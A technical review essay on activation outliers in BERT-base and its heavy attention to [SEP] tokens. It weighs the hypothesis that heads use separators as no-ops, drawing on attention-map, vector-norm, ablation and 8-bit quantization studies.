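# Activation outliers in BERT and attention to separator tokens

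## How a BERT layer works and what counts as an outlier

Activation outliers are values inside a neural network that lie far outside the range of the values around them. In BERT, a network that turns text into vectors, they keep appearing in the same few coordinates of those vectors. Many of BERT's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, also put most of their attention on a separator marker that means almost nothing. A hypothesis from 2021 links these two facts. Judging it requires knowing how a BERT layer works and what each paper means by "outlier", because researchers have used the word for at least three different things.

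### The network and its input

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes of the model, and the smaller one, BERT-base, is the main subject here. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all, and 110 million parameters. BERT is an encoder, which means it takes in a whole passage at once instead of producing text one word after another as a chatbot does. Every token can draw on tokens to its left and right.

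A token is a word or a piece of a word ("flightless" becomes two tokens) from a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. BERT's preprocessing also inserts two special tokens: [CLS] at the start of every input and [SEP] at the end of each segment of text. A pair of sentences therefore enters the network like this:

[CLS] the man went to the store [SEP] he bought a gallon of milk [SEP]

That makes fifteen tokens. For each one, BERT adds three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and its segment. It then normalizes the sum to get the token's first hidden state, a list of 768 numbers. Every layer takes one such list per token and outputs another of the same length, so we can follow a single coordinate, such as number 308, through the whole network.

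BERT was trained on two tasks, using 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In the main task, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and the network predicts what they were. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In the second task, the network uses the final hidden state of [CLS] to predict whether the second segment followed the first in the source text, which is true half the time. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) point out in *What Does BERT Look At?* that [SEP] is present in every input and is never masked during training. Neither task requires a prediction at [SEP], which may be part of why the network could use its hidden state for something else.

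### Inside one layer

BERT's layers follow, almost unchanged, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. A layer begins with attention. Each head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token, each a vector of 64 numbers. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of every token in the input, divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function:

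$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and the head's output $o_i$ is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$. If an input has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the top score from 2 to 8 gives its token 99.9% of the attention.

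Softmax attention weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. No weight is ever exactly zero, however low its score. A head can still perform what is called a no-op in the literature, leaving a token's hidden state almost unchanged, but only if the value vectors it averages are tiny or cancel one another out.

The layer then joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end (12 × 64 = 768) and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection. It adds this attention output to the hidden state that entered the layer, a step called the residual addition. When the attention output is near zero, the addition barely changes the hidden state.

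Next comes LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, devised to stabilise training. For one token's vector $x$ it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 768 coordinates, standardises each coordinate, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and a learned bias $\beta_j$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{x_j - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{k=1}^{768} x_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{k=1}^{768} (x_k - \mu)^2$$

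The scales and biases are the same for every token and every text, but the mean and deviation are computed from each token's own vector. This limits how extreme a standardised value can be. If 767 coordinates of a vector are equal and one is larger, the larger one has a standardised value of $\sqrt{767}$, or about 27.7, however large it is. No coordinate of any 768-number vector can exceed that. Increasing an already dominant coordinate therefore barely changes its own standardised value, but it shrinks the standardised differences among all the other coordinates.

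After LayerNorm the vector enters the feed-forward network, or FFN, which treats each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and contracts them to 768 again. A second residual addition and a second LayerNorm finish the layer. With $x$ for the hidden states that come in and $y$ for those that go out, the whole sequence is

$$a = \text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Attention}(x)), \qquad y = \text{LayerNorm}(a + \text{FFN}(a))$$

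This order, with LayerNorm after each addition, is post-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared it with pre-norm, where LayerNorm acts on the input of each block and the addition comes last, as in $x + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(x))$. They found pre-norm easier to train, and most later models use it. In a pre-norm network, nothing rescales the running sum until the end, so a huge value can persist from layer to layer. BERT instead applies LayerNorm to every sum before the next block receives it.

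### Three things that go by the name of outlier

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, study activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. They count an activation as an outlier if it lies more than six standard deviations from the mean of its tensor, the full block of numbers output by one step of one layer. For an input of 128 tokens, the FFN of a single layer outputs 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers. If these followed a normal distribution, about two in a billion would fall outside six standard deviations, or roughly one in every 5,000 inputs. The rule is therefore strict, but it is also purely relative. It sets no minimum size for an outlier, and a few enormous values will inflate the standard deviation on which the threshold depends.

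In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for outliers in the network's parameters, which required no input text. In each layer, they compared the 768 scales of the final LayerNorm with one another, and did the same for its 768 biases. They count a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its scale and its bias both lie at least three standard deviations from their respective means in at least half of the layers. Two coordinates of BERT-base qualify, 308 and 381 (counting from zero). According to the means and standard deviations in the paper's appendix, 308 meets both criteria in eight of the twelve layers and 381 in seven. The thresholds involve some judgement. Kovaleva and colleagues relaxed the layer requirement to a third for BERT-large, and the distance to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

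"Extreme" is a safer description of these parameters than "high-magnitude", the term in the paper's abstract, because the scales are often below average. The scale at coordinate 381 is below average in all twelve layers. At 308 it is below average in eight layers and the largest of all 768 in the other four. In layer 11, coordinate 381 has a scale of 0.185, against a mean of 0.817, and the largest bias in the layer, 1.234. Any token whose standardised value at this coordinate is between −1 and 1 therefore leaves the LayerNorm with a value between 1.05 and 1.42, so the output is nearly constant across these tokens.

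The third usage comes from work on large language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. The largest they list for Meta's LLaMA2-7B is 2,622, where the median is 0.2. Each massive activation belongs to one token and one coordinate. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) also places them in very few fixed coordinates and on particular types of token.

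This last definition cannot be applied to BERT unchanged, because BERT's hidden states come out of a LayerNorm, where a standardised value cannot exceed 27.7. In layers 8 to 11 of BERT-base, the largest LayerNorm scale is 1.671, so even with the bias no coordinate of those hidden states can reach 50, let alone 100. Finding very large values in BERT requires looking just before the LayerNorm, at the FFN output or the residual sum.

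Different definitions of an outlier can also pick out different coordinates. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) counted six-sigma outliers in the late layers of a BERT-base model and found the most at coordinate 180, not 308 or 381. Sun and colleagues compared massive activations with "outlier features" in two LLaMA2 models and found no coordinate in common. Dettmers and colleagues had earlier defined outlier features as coordinates that are large at many tokens and in many layers. Until someone shows that two kinds of outlier coincide in the same model, a result about one only suggests what may be true of the other.

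### Why outliers spoil 8-bit arithmetic

Much of the interest in activation outliers comes from engineers who want to run networks on cheaper hardware. Quantization stores numbers as small integers. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for a tensor to a quarter, and integer arithmetic is faster and uses less energy. The usual method spreads evenly spaced levels over the range of the tensor. With $b$ bits the distance between neighbouring levels, as *Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization* (2025) defines it, is

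$$s = \frac{\max - \min}{2^b - 1}$$

and each number moves to the nearest level. The rounding error is then at most half a step, as *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) sets out.

Suppose a tensor's values run from 0 to 2.55. Eight bits give 256 levels, so the step between levels is 2.55/255 = 0.01, and rounding moves no value by more than 0.005. Adding a single value of 255 makes the range a hundred times wider, so the step grows to 1. A value of 0.3 then becomes 0, and 1.2 becomes 1. The original values, which were spread over 256 levels, now all round to 0, 1, 2 or 3. Clipping to the old range would keep the step at 0.01, but it would also turn 255 into 2.55. If the network relies on that value, clipping does more harm than the coarser rounding.

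*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) estimates the precision lost when all tokens share one scale. The loss in effective bits is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the spread in size between tokens, so a hundredfold spread removes about 6.6 of 8 bits.

Giving each coordinate its own range would limit the loss of precision to the coordinates with outliers, but it would require extra rescaling inside every matrix multiplication, so a single range per tensor remains the convenient choice. When Bondarenko and colleagues used this approach on BERT-base in 2021, storing both weights and activations as 8-bit integers (W8A8), the model's average score on a standard set of language tasks fell from 83.06 to 71.03. With 8-bit weights and full-precision activations, the score was 83.23, so the drop came from quantizing the activations.

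That set of tasks is GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled to test language understanding across many kinds of data. Researchers take the pre-trained BERT, train it a little further on one task at a time (fine-tuning), and record the score. Three of the tasks matter most here:

- MNLI: given two sentences, decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.
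- QNLI: given a question and a sentence, decide whether the sentence contains the answer.
- STS-B: rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5; the score is the correlation with human ratings.

Devlin and colleagues report scores of 84.6, 90.5 and 85.8 for BERT-base on these three tasks. All three use pairs of texts, so each input contains two [SEP] tokens.

### The hypothesis

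Bondarenko and colleagues proposed the link between outliers and separators in an appendix to their 2021 paper and explained it in detail in 2023. When a head has no useful update for a token, it gives nearly all of its attention to [SEP] or another token with little content. Training has made the value vectors of these tokens small, so the head performs a no-op, leaving the original token's representation nearly unchanged. Softmax can concentrate attention on so few tokens only if their scores are far above the rest. Outliers in the FFN output of one layer remain after LayerNorm and produce this gap in the next layer.

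The first of these claims could be true even if the second is false, because heads might well use [SEP] for no-ops without relying on outliers. Attention maps, which record where each head's attention goes, bear mainly on the first claim. Measurements of activations show whether outliers occur at the tokens that receive the attention. Neither kind of evidence can establish causation. Algebra can show whether a large coordinate could steer a head in the way the hypothesis requires. Ablations, in which researchers set chosen parameters to zero, test whether the network depends on its outlier dimensions, though it may depend on them for reasons unrelated to [SEP].

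Retraining is the most direct test of cause, but it takes the most compute. Some researchers have changed the training data, and others have redesigned the attention mechanism so that a head can contribute almost nothing without relying on outliers. If the second claim is right, networks with these redesigned heads should develop far smaller outliers. Comparisons with other transformers show how much of the account is specific to BERT, with its post-norm layers and [SEP] tokens.

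## Attention maps: how much BERT attends to separators

An attention map is a grid with one row and one column per token. Row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to every token in the input. A column that is dark from top to bottom marks a token that nearly all the others attend to. BERT-base produces 144 of these grids for every input, one per head. They are very easy to collect, and in 2019 two groups collected large numbers of them.

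Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia and averaged each head's attention to each type of token. Each segment consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, at most 128 tokens long, laid out as in BERT's pre-training but with no words masked. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. If heads spread their attention evenly over 128 tokens, the two separators would get about 1.6% of it, so they received over thirty times that.

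BERT's early heads often attend to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the deep layers to full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues point out that full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data after "the", so all of these tokens are reliably present in the input. They saw a similar pattern in the uncased version of BERT, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

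Many heads have attention patterns that don't center on separators. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, give more than half of their attention on average to the previous token, and five others give more than half to the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no single word gets more than about a tenth of it.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted the maps by shape. (Kovaleva also led the 2021 search for outlier dimensions in *BERT Busters*.) They took maps from BERT models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks and labelled about 400 of them by hand, using five classes:

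- Vertical: most tokens attend to the same one or two tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP].
- Diagonal: each token attends to the one before or after it.
- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of these two patterns.
- Block: tokens attend within their own sentence, in inputs that contain two.
- Heterogeneous: everything else.

Vertical maps made up 30% of the labelled sample. Kovaleva and colleagues then trained an image classifier on the labels and applied it to up to 1,000 examples per task. The heterogeneous class, which they thought most likely to reflect linguistic structure, ranged from 32% of maps on a paraphrase task (MRPC) to 61% on a duplicate-question task (QQP). These figures are rough because the classifier scored 0.86 out of 1 on the labelled maps. The remaining maps include diagonal and block maps as well as vertical ones.

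The researchers expected some of the vertical stripes to mark meaningful words, so they measured attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. Fine-tuning raised attention to some of these in a few heads, but they still received negligible attention compared with [CLS] and [SEP]. On every task, earlier layers again favoured [CLS] and later ones [SEP]. The researchers concluded that the stripes generally come from pre-training and have little to do with the task.

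### Does [SEP] hold a summary of its segment?

Heavy attention to [SEP] would make sense if its hidden state contained useful information. Some heads might collect information about a whole segment in that segment's [SEP] token, and other heads might then retrieve it.

This would require [SEP] to attend broadly over its segment, but Clark and colleagues found that heads direct more than 90% of [SEP]'s attention to itself and the other [SEP]. Attention from [CLS] is much broader in the last layer, where BERT's second training task uses that token's final hidden state. Its entropy (a measure of spread) is 3.89 nats, the same as for even attention over about 49 tokens.

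This argument is incomplete, because the remaining tenth of [SEP]'s attention could still bring in a good deal of information if ordinary words supply larger vectors than [SEP] does, and an attention map does not record the size of vectors. The idea that [SEP] aggregates information also persists. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever their relevance. It describes [CLS] and [SEP] as "global semantic aggregators", but also describes special tokens as repositories for redundant attention. Aggregation is a reasonable description of [CLS] in the last layer, but the maps favour the repository description for [SEP].

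### Head 8-10: an example of a no-op

Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply. Their best example is head 8-10, the tenth head in layer 8, which links direct objects to their verbs.

"What Does BERT Look At?" tested one of BERT's attention heads on Wall Street Journal articles with grammatical annotations. In that head, direct objects attended most to their verb 86.8% of the time. The best rule based on position alone, which always picks the word two places to the left, was right 40.0% of the time. That rule finds the verb in "bought a gallon" but not in "bought a whole gallon".

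Most words are not direct objects, but softmax still makes the head distribute their attention. In head 8-10, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. In "he bought a gallon of milk", we would therefore expect "gallon", the direct object, to attend to "bought", and "of" to attend to [SEP]. If the vector that [SEP] supplies is small, the head then updates "gallon" but barely changes "of".

Clark and colleagues excluded [SEP] and [CLS] when they picked the most-attended word, but they report that including these tokens makes little difference to the accuracy of most heads. If that holds for head 8-10, its direct objects attend more to their verbs than to [SEP]. The evidence about the other words is weaker because it comes from example maps, and they don't count how many heads switch to [SEP] in this way.

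### The gradient test

If attention to [SEP] is a no-op, slightly changing it should hardly affect BERT's predictions. To check this, Clark and colleagues computed a gradient for every attention weight, which measures how fast the error on masked words changes as that weight changes. The gradients for [SEP] become very small from layer 5 onwards, which is also where attention to [SEP] becomes high.

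The formula for a head's output, $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, shows what this test picks up. Writing $L$ for the error, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient is small if the value vector $v_j$ is short or points in a direction that has little effect on the error. So the result is a clue about the value vectors of [SEP].

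Attention to [SEP] could still matter a great deal despite the small gradient, because it keeps attention away from tokens that would change the output. The gradient describes a small change in one weight while all the others stay fixed, but softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so any attention taken from [SEP] has to go to other tokens. Suppose a token gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP], where the gradient is 0.01, and 0.1 to a word where the gradient is 1. Lowering the weight on [SEP] by 0.1, with nothing else changed, alters the error by 0.001. Moving the whole 0.9 to the word alters it by about 0.89, assuming the gradients stay constant over so large a step.

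### Attention weight times vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors directly. They rewrote the output of a head so that the output projection applies to each token separately:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ entering the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ are the head's value matrix and bias, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output projection. Token $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, whose norm is the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times the norm of $f(x_j)$.

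In head 4 of layer 2, the length of $f(x)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Imagine an input in which a token gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP], with a vector at the bottom of that range, and 0.1 to a word at the top of it. The contributions are

$$0.9 \times 0.96 \approx 0.86 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 12.66 \approx 1.27$$

The word contributes more than [SEP], although it receives a ninth of the attention. But the lengths vary more in this head than in any other. Averaged over all heads, the standard deviation of the lengths is 22% of the mean.

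Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had prepared. The attention weights alone were again remarkably large for [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation. When they multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it scales, the contributions of these tokens were generally small, even though the figure for [SEP] is the sum for both separators.

Attention weight and vector length tend to offset each other. For [SEP], the rank correlation between them is −0.69, so the more attention a [SEP] receives, the shorter its vector tends to be. The correlation is −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This is the best evidence for the no-op from observing an unmodified BERT. It also mostly addresses the gap in the argument about segment summaries, because even if [SEP] did collect information about its segment,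 the heads that attend to it most would take very little of it.

The short vectors come mainly from the value and output matrices. Hidden states vary much less in length, with a standard deviation of 12% of the mean, probably because they have just passed through a LayerNorm. Training seems to have shaped the matrices so that they map [SEP] to a short vector.

Kobayashi and colleagues reproduced BERT's training data to count how often each word occurs, and found that common words generally have short vectors, as [SEP] does. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector is 0.75, or 0.69 without special tokens and punctuation. [SEP] is the 28th most common entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000, so we should expect it to have a short vector whether or not heads use it for no-ops. But frequency does not explain the attention to [SEP], since the correlation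 between frequency rank and attention weight across all words is only 0.06.

A head can still affect the output when one token contributes little. In the example above, the head still adds the word's 1.27 to the output. A head is a true no-op only if the contributions of all the tokens together are small compared with the hidden state they are added to, which has an average length of about 20. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the contributions one token at a time, so they did not test this directly.

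*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) analyzed the same five patterns, using gradients to trace each head's output back to the input tokens. In this analysis, the vertical pattern faded, and heads that attend mostly to [SEP] and [CLS] looked much like heterogeneous ones. Kobayashi and colleagues object that this kind of gradient ignores the size of the vector $f(x)$, because differentiating $\alpha f(x)$ with respect to $f(x)$ gives only $\alpha$, the attention weight. Clark and colleagues instead differentiated with respect to $\alpha$, which gives only $f(x)$ and leaves out the attention weight. Neither gradient measures how much a token contributes, because that depends on the product $\alpha f(x)$.

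A more recent alternative to the no-op explanation has the same problem. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) also find that attention in BERT and the related XLM-RoBERTa moves from the start token to the end token with depth. They interpret these tokens as anchors, reference points that let the network keep the other vectors in a consistent arrangement. But their topological measurements start from the attention weights, with the distance between two tokens defined as 1 minus the weight. They also argue that a short key vector stops the anchor from dominating the output. This is mistaken, because keys only affect the scores, and the size of the output depends on the values. The measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues count against this reading of BERT but don't rule it out, since a short value vector that stays the same across texts might still work as an anchor.

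### The exception: BERT trained on Java

Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained a BERT-base model from scratch on about 165,000 samples of Java code with the comments removed. Average attention to the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP] stayed between 0 and 0.10, far below the top of the 0 to 0.6 range they give for English. Identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, received 30% to 45% of the attention in most layers.

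Some of this gap comes from how the attention is calculated. Sharma and Fard divide the attention that a special token receives by the number of times it occurs, whereas Clark and colleagues count both [SEP] tokens together, as their baseline of 1/64 implies. For an input with two separators, undoing the division turns 0.10 into 0.20, which is still only a third of 0.6. An input would need six separators for the division to explain the whole difference. The division cannot explain the low figure for [CLS], which occurs only once. The Java project's repository, *Code Attention BERT*, lists the analysis code by Clark and colleagues among its starting points, so the two calculations are probably otherwise similar.

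The comparison with identifiers is more doubtful. The 35% figure must be a total for all the identifiers in a sample, because if each one received 35% of the attention, three would exceed 100%. Sharma and Fard note that identifiers are among the most frequent tokens in code. A single token with a weight of 0.10 in an input of 128 tokens gets almost thirteen times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. The Java model may therefore give more attention to [SEP] than to a typical identifier, even though identifiers get more in total.

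*Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023) reports the opposite result for CodeBERT, another model of code. CodeBERT has the same design as RoBERTa and was trained on six programming languages paired with natural language. Saad and Sharma studied it on 5,000 samples each of Java and Python. Its equivalents of [CLS] and [SEP] received more attention on average than any other type of token. Attention to the start marker peaked in layers 2 to 4 and attention to the end marker between layers 5 and 7, much as in English. When Saad and Sharma multiplied the attention weights by the vector lengths, following Kobayashi and colleagues, the special tokens contributed less than identifiers or the symbols of the programming language.

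So code by itself does not prevent the pattern. The Java model's low figures may be due to its short training, four days on a single graphics processor. Su and colleagues report that attention sinks in large language models appear only after enough training on enough data. Another possible reason is that Java is full of semicolons and braces, which might serve the same function as [SEP] in English. These symbols received the most attention in the Java model's final layer. Short training looks like the better explanation, because CodeBERT's input also contains semicolons and braces, yet it still attends to its special tokens. But this remains a guess, because CodeBERT's training data also included natural language, and Sharma and Fard did not measure vector lengths.

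### Are heads that attend to [SEP] dispensable?

A head whose attention is mostly a no-op might be unnecessary. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in their fine-tuned models by replacing the learned attention with equal weights for every token. Disabling some heads lowered the scores, but on every task disabling certain others raised them. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling the whole first layer raised the score on RTE, a small entailment task, by 3.2 points.

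This suggests that BERT has more heads than it needs for these tasks, but it is a poor test of the no-op. With equal attention, a head still adds an average of every token's vector to the hidden state, which a head doing a no-op avoids. Kovaleva and colleagues also did not report the effects separately for heads with vertical maps.

*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) compares the attention patterns of "super-survivors", heads that remained after pruning permanently removed others, with those of all 144 heads. The super-survivors had considerably more vertical and block patterns. Survival had almost no correlation with heterogeneous attention (0.015 for the raw maps and 0.025 after weighting by vector length). This suggests that vertical attention is not a sign of a useless head, since pruning should remove useless heads first.

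Direct objects are a small share of the words in a text, so a head that handles them well, such as head 8-10, may still direct most of its attention to [SEP]. Averaged over a whole text, its attention map would look much like that of a head with no function.

Recent research on idle heads has focused on large language models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much attention each head gives to the first token, a common attention sink in these models, and then removes heads one at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing the heads that attend most to the first token had very little effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of finding inactive heads, which it defines as heads whose output can be set to zero. Different measures pick out different heads,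 even when each threshold is set to flag about 10% of them, which is a reason for caution about relying on any single measure.

*Pruning for Performance* (2025) describes a multilingual BERT that classifies idioms and metaphors in Konkani, an Indian language. The researchers removed the 12 of its 144 heads that had an importance score of zero. This score is the average size of the gradient of the error with respect to the head's output, which makes it unsuitable for finding no-ops. A head can output almost nothing and still have a large gradient, because the gradient depends on how the error would change if the output changed.

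*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) proposes a better criterion, which is to look for tokens with both a high attention weight and a low value norm. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these two factors in BERT. The 2026 paper also warns that punctuation often gathers context from the words before it, so attention to punctuation may carry information. The same may be true in BERT's deep layers, where heads shift their attention from [SEP] to full stops and commas. The negative correlation between attention weight and vector length is much weaker for punctuation than for [SEP], so the evidence that attention to punctuation is a no-op is also weaker.

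### What an attention map cannot show

Attention maps combined with vector lengths make a good case that BERT uses [SEP] for no-ops. They say almost nothing about how a head manages to concentrate its attention there. Suppose one token in an input of 128 receives 0.9 of the attention and the other 127 share the rest equally. Its score must then be higher than theirs by

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1/127}\right) = \ln(1143) \approx 7.0$$

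The hidden states used to compute that score have 768 coordinates each. A difference of 7 produces the same attention map whether it comes from one very large coordinate, as the outlier hypothesis requires, or from hundreds of ordinary coordinates that each add a little.

Later work found small value vectors in heads linked to outliers, and *BERT Busters* reported that the vertical pattern disappears when outlier dimensions are disabled. Attention maps of an intact network could not have shown either result. To find out whether outliers occur at [SEP], researchers had to measure the activations directly.

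## Activation measurements: where the outliers lie

Bondarenko and colleagues came across BERT's activation outliers in 2021, while trying to explain why 8-bit arithmetic sharply lowered the model's scores on some tasks and barely affected others. The GLUE average fell from 83.06 to 71.03, but the losses were uneven. MNLI dropped from 84.91 to 50.31, and QNLI from 91.58 to 52.32, little better than guessing between two answers. SST-2, a sentiment task, lost only 0.57 points, and MRPC lost nothing. The number of separators can't explain the difference, because MRPC and MNLI inputs both contain two [SEP] tokens. With only the weights in 8 bits, MNLI stayed at 84.58 and QNLI at 91.43, so these losses also came from quantizing the activations.

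### Tracing the loss to one addition

A BERT layer produces many activation tensors, and quantizing any of them might have caused the loss in performance. Bondarenko and colleagues kept the weights at full precision, quantized all the activations, and then left one kind of activation at a time unquantized.

| Activations left at full precision | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67 | 50.74 |
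| Scores entering the softmax | 42.54 | 51.84 |
| Sum of the input embeddings | 46.82 | 51.22 |
| Attention output | 46.57 | 50.98 |
| Attention weights | 50.35 | 50.23 |
| Residual sum after the FFN | 82.56 | 89.73 |
| All | 84.91 | 91.58 |

With all activations quantized, the MNLI score in this test is 42.67, lower than the headline figure of 50.31, because this test used the simplest method of setting the quantization ranges and the headline figure came from the best of several methods.

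Leaving the residual sum after the FFN unquantized recovers 94% of the accuracy lost on MNLI, while each of the other changes recovers less than a fifth. Most of the loss occurs late in the network, since leaving this sum unquantized in layers 10 and 11 alone brings MNLI accuracy to 81.24%.

The residual sum is $a + \text{FFN}(a)$, where $a$ is the FFN's input. In layer 11, the FFN's output has a far wider range than its input, but a single 8-bit scale has to cover both. Bondarenko and colleagues addressed this by using 16 bits for 36 of the 161 activation tensors they quantized, including this sum. This brought the GLUE average back to 82.43.

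### A few coordinates, the same in every text

In ten MNLI inputs, the outliers, defined as values more than six standard deviations from the mean, fell in the same few coordinates each time. In one input plotted token by token, they coincided with the [SEP] tokens. In one attention head in layer 11, a few coordinates of the queries and keys decide how strongly tokens attend to [SEP].

Outliers again appeared in only a few coordinates in plots for all twelve layers, using texts from MNLI, STS-B and MRPC. Bondarenko and colleagues inferred that pre-training had determined these coordinates before any fine-tuning.

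Their remedy is a stronger test of this than the plots. They sorted the 768 coordinates by range, then divided them into a few equal groups and gave each group its own range. The sorting was meant to put all the outliers in one group.

If seven coordinates reach −50 and the other 761 stay between −1 and 1, a single range must run from −50 to 1. The step between levels is then 51/255 = 0.2, so the other 761 coordinates share only about ten levels. If the coordinates are sorted and split into three groups of 256, the step stays at 0.2 in the group with the outliers but shrinks to 2/255, or about 0.008, in the other two.

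On QNLI, the score was 51.73 with a single range and 91.07 with three sorted groups, slightly better than the 90.66 with a separate range for every coordinate. On MNLI, the scores were 45.60, 80.64 and 80.97, in the same order.

Bondarenko and colleagues sorted the coordinates only once, using a small sample of texts, and kept that order for every new input. If outliers moved between coordinates from text to text, they would have landed in other groups and prevented the recovery. The recovery therefore confirms that the outliers stay in the same coordinates. It also shows that BERT still works well with coarsely rounded outliers, and that the harm came from the precision other coordinates lost because of them. It provides no evidence about [SEP], because the method treats every token alike.

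Even without sorting, splitting the coordinates into three groups (0–255, 256–511 and 512–767) raised the MNLI score to 76.43. Every group probably contained outliers, since the seven outlier coordinates that the same team listed in 2023 are spread across all three. The partial recovery suggests that the outliers differ considerably in size and that some groups contained only the smaller ones.

### The 2026 reproduction

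Kaliaperumal (2026) repeated the experiment on QNLI in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*. W8A8 quantization lowered BERT-base's accuracy from 89.66 to 54.33. Keeping the FFN outputs, the attention outputs and the inputs to the residual sums at 16 bits restored it to 89.42. The study covers one task and one training run, but its results agree closely with those from 2021.

Grouping worked less well, with accuracy of 49.46 for two groups, 66.12 for three and 86.18 for four, whereas the 2021 method reached 91.07 with only three. This is probably because Kaliaperumal sorted the coordinates and then spread the largest ones across the groups, so that outliers widened the range of every group. Bondarenko and colleagues did the opposite. If only two or three coordinates were extreme, at least one of the four groups would contain none of them, which would explain the recovery with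 four groups.

Kaliaperumal also tried keeping a single range but clipping it at a high percentile of the activations. Accuracy stayed around 50.54 whether the range left out the top 1% of values or only the top 0.01%. This score and the 49.46 from two groups add up to exactly 100, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always no. Kaliaperumal concludes that the extreme values carry information the network needs. That may be true, but this test doesn't separate the effect of clipping from that of rounding, because accuracy was already down to 54.33 without clipping and had little room to fall further.

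In Kaliaperumal's measurements on 64 validation examples, kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution's extremes stretch, rose from 9 at the input embeddings to 271 in layer 11. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The top 1% of coordinates, about eight, contributed 15% of the sum of squared activations at the input and 55% in layer 11. Kaliaperumal attributes this growth to values accumulating through the residual additions. However, the formula behind this explanation omits LayerNorm, which BERT applies after every addition.

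### Counting outliers by token

The link between outliers and [SEP] in the 2021 plots was judged only by eye. In their 2023 paper, Bondarenko and colleagues counted the outliers. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, ran the MNLI validation set through the model, and recorded every six-sigma outlier in the FFN outputs of layers 10 and 11. More than 97% of these outliers occurred at delimiter tokens ([SEP], full stops and commas).

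Delimiters are a small part of any text. For example, they make up 12.5% of a 40-token input with two separators, two full stops and a comma. Outliers are therefore far more concentrated at delimiters than they would be by chance. However, the 97% figure doesn't measure how many delimiters have an outlier, and it combines [SEP] with punctuation.

All the outliers lay in seven coordinates: 123, 180, 225, 308, 381, 526 and 720. Most of them were in 180 and 720.

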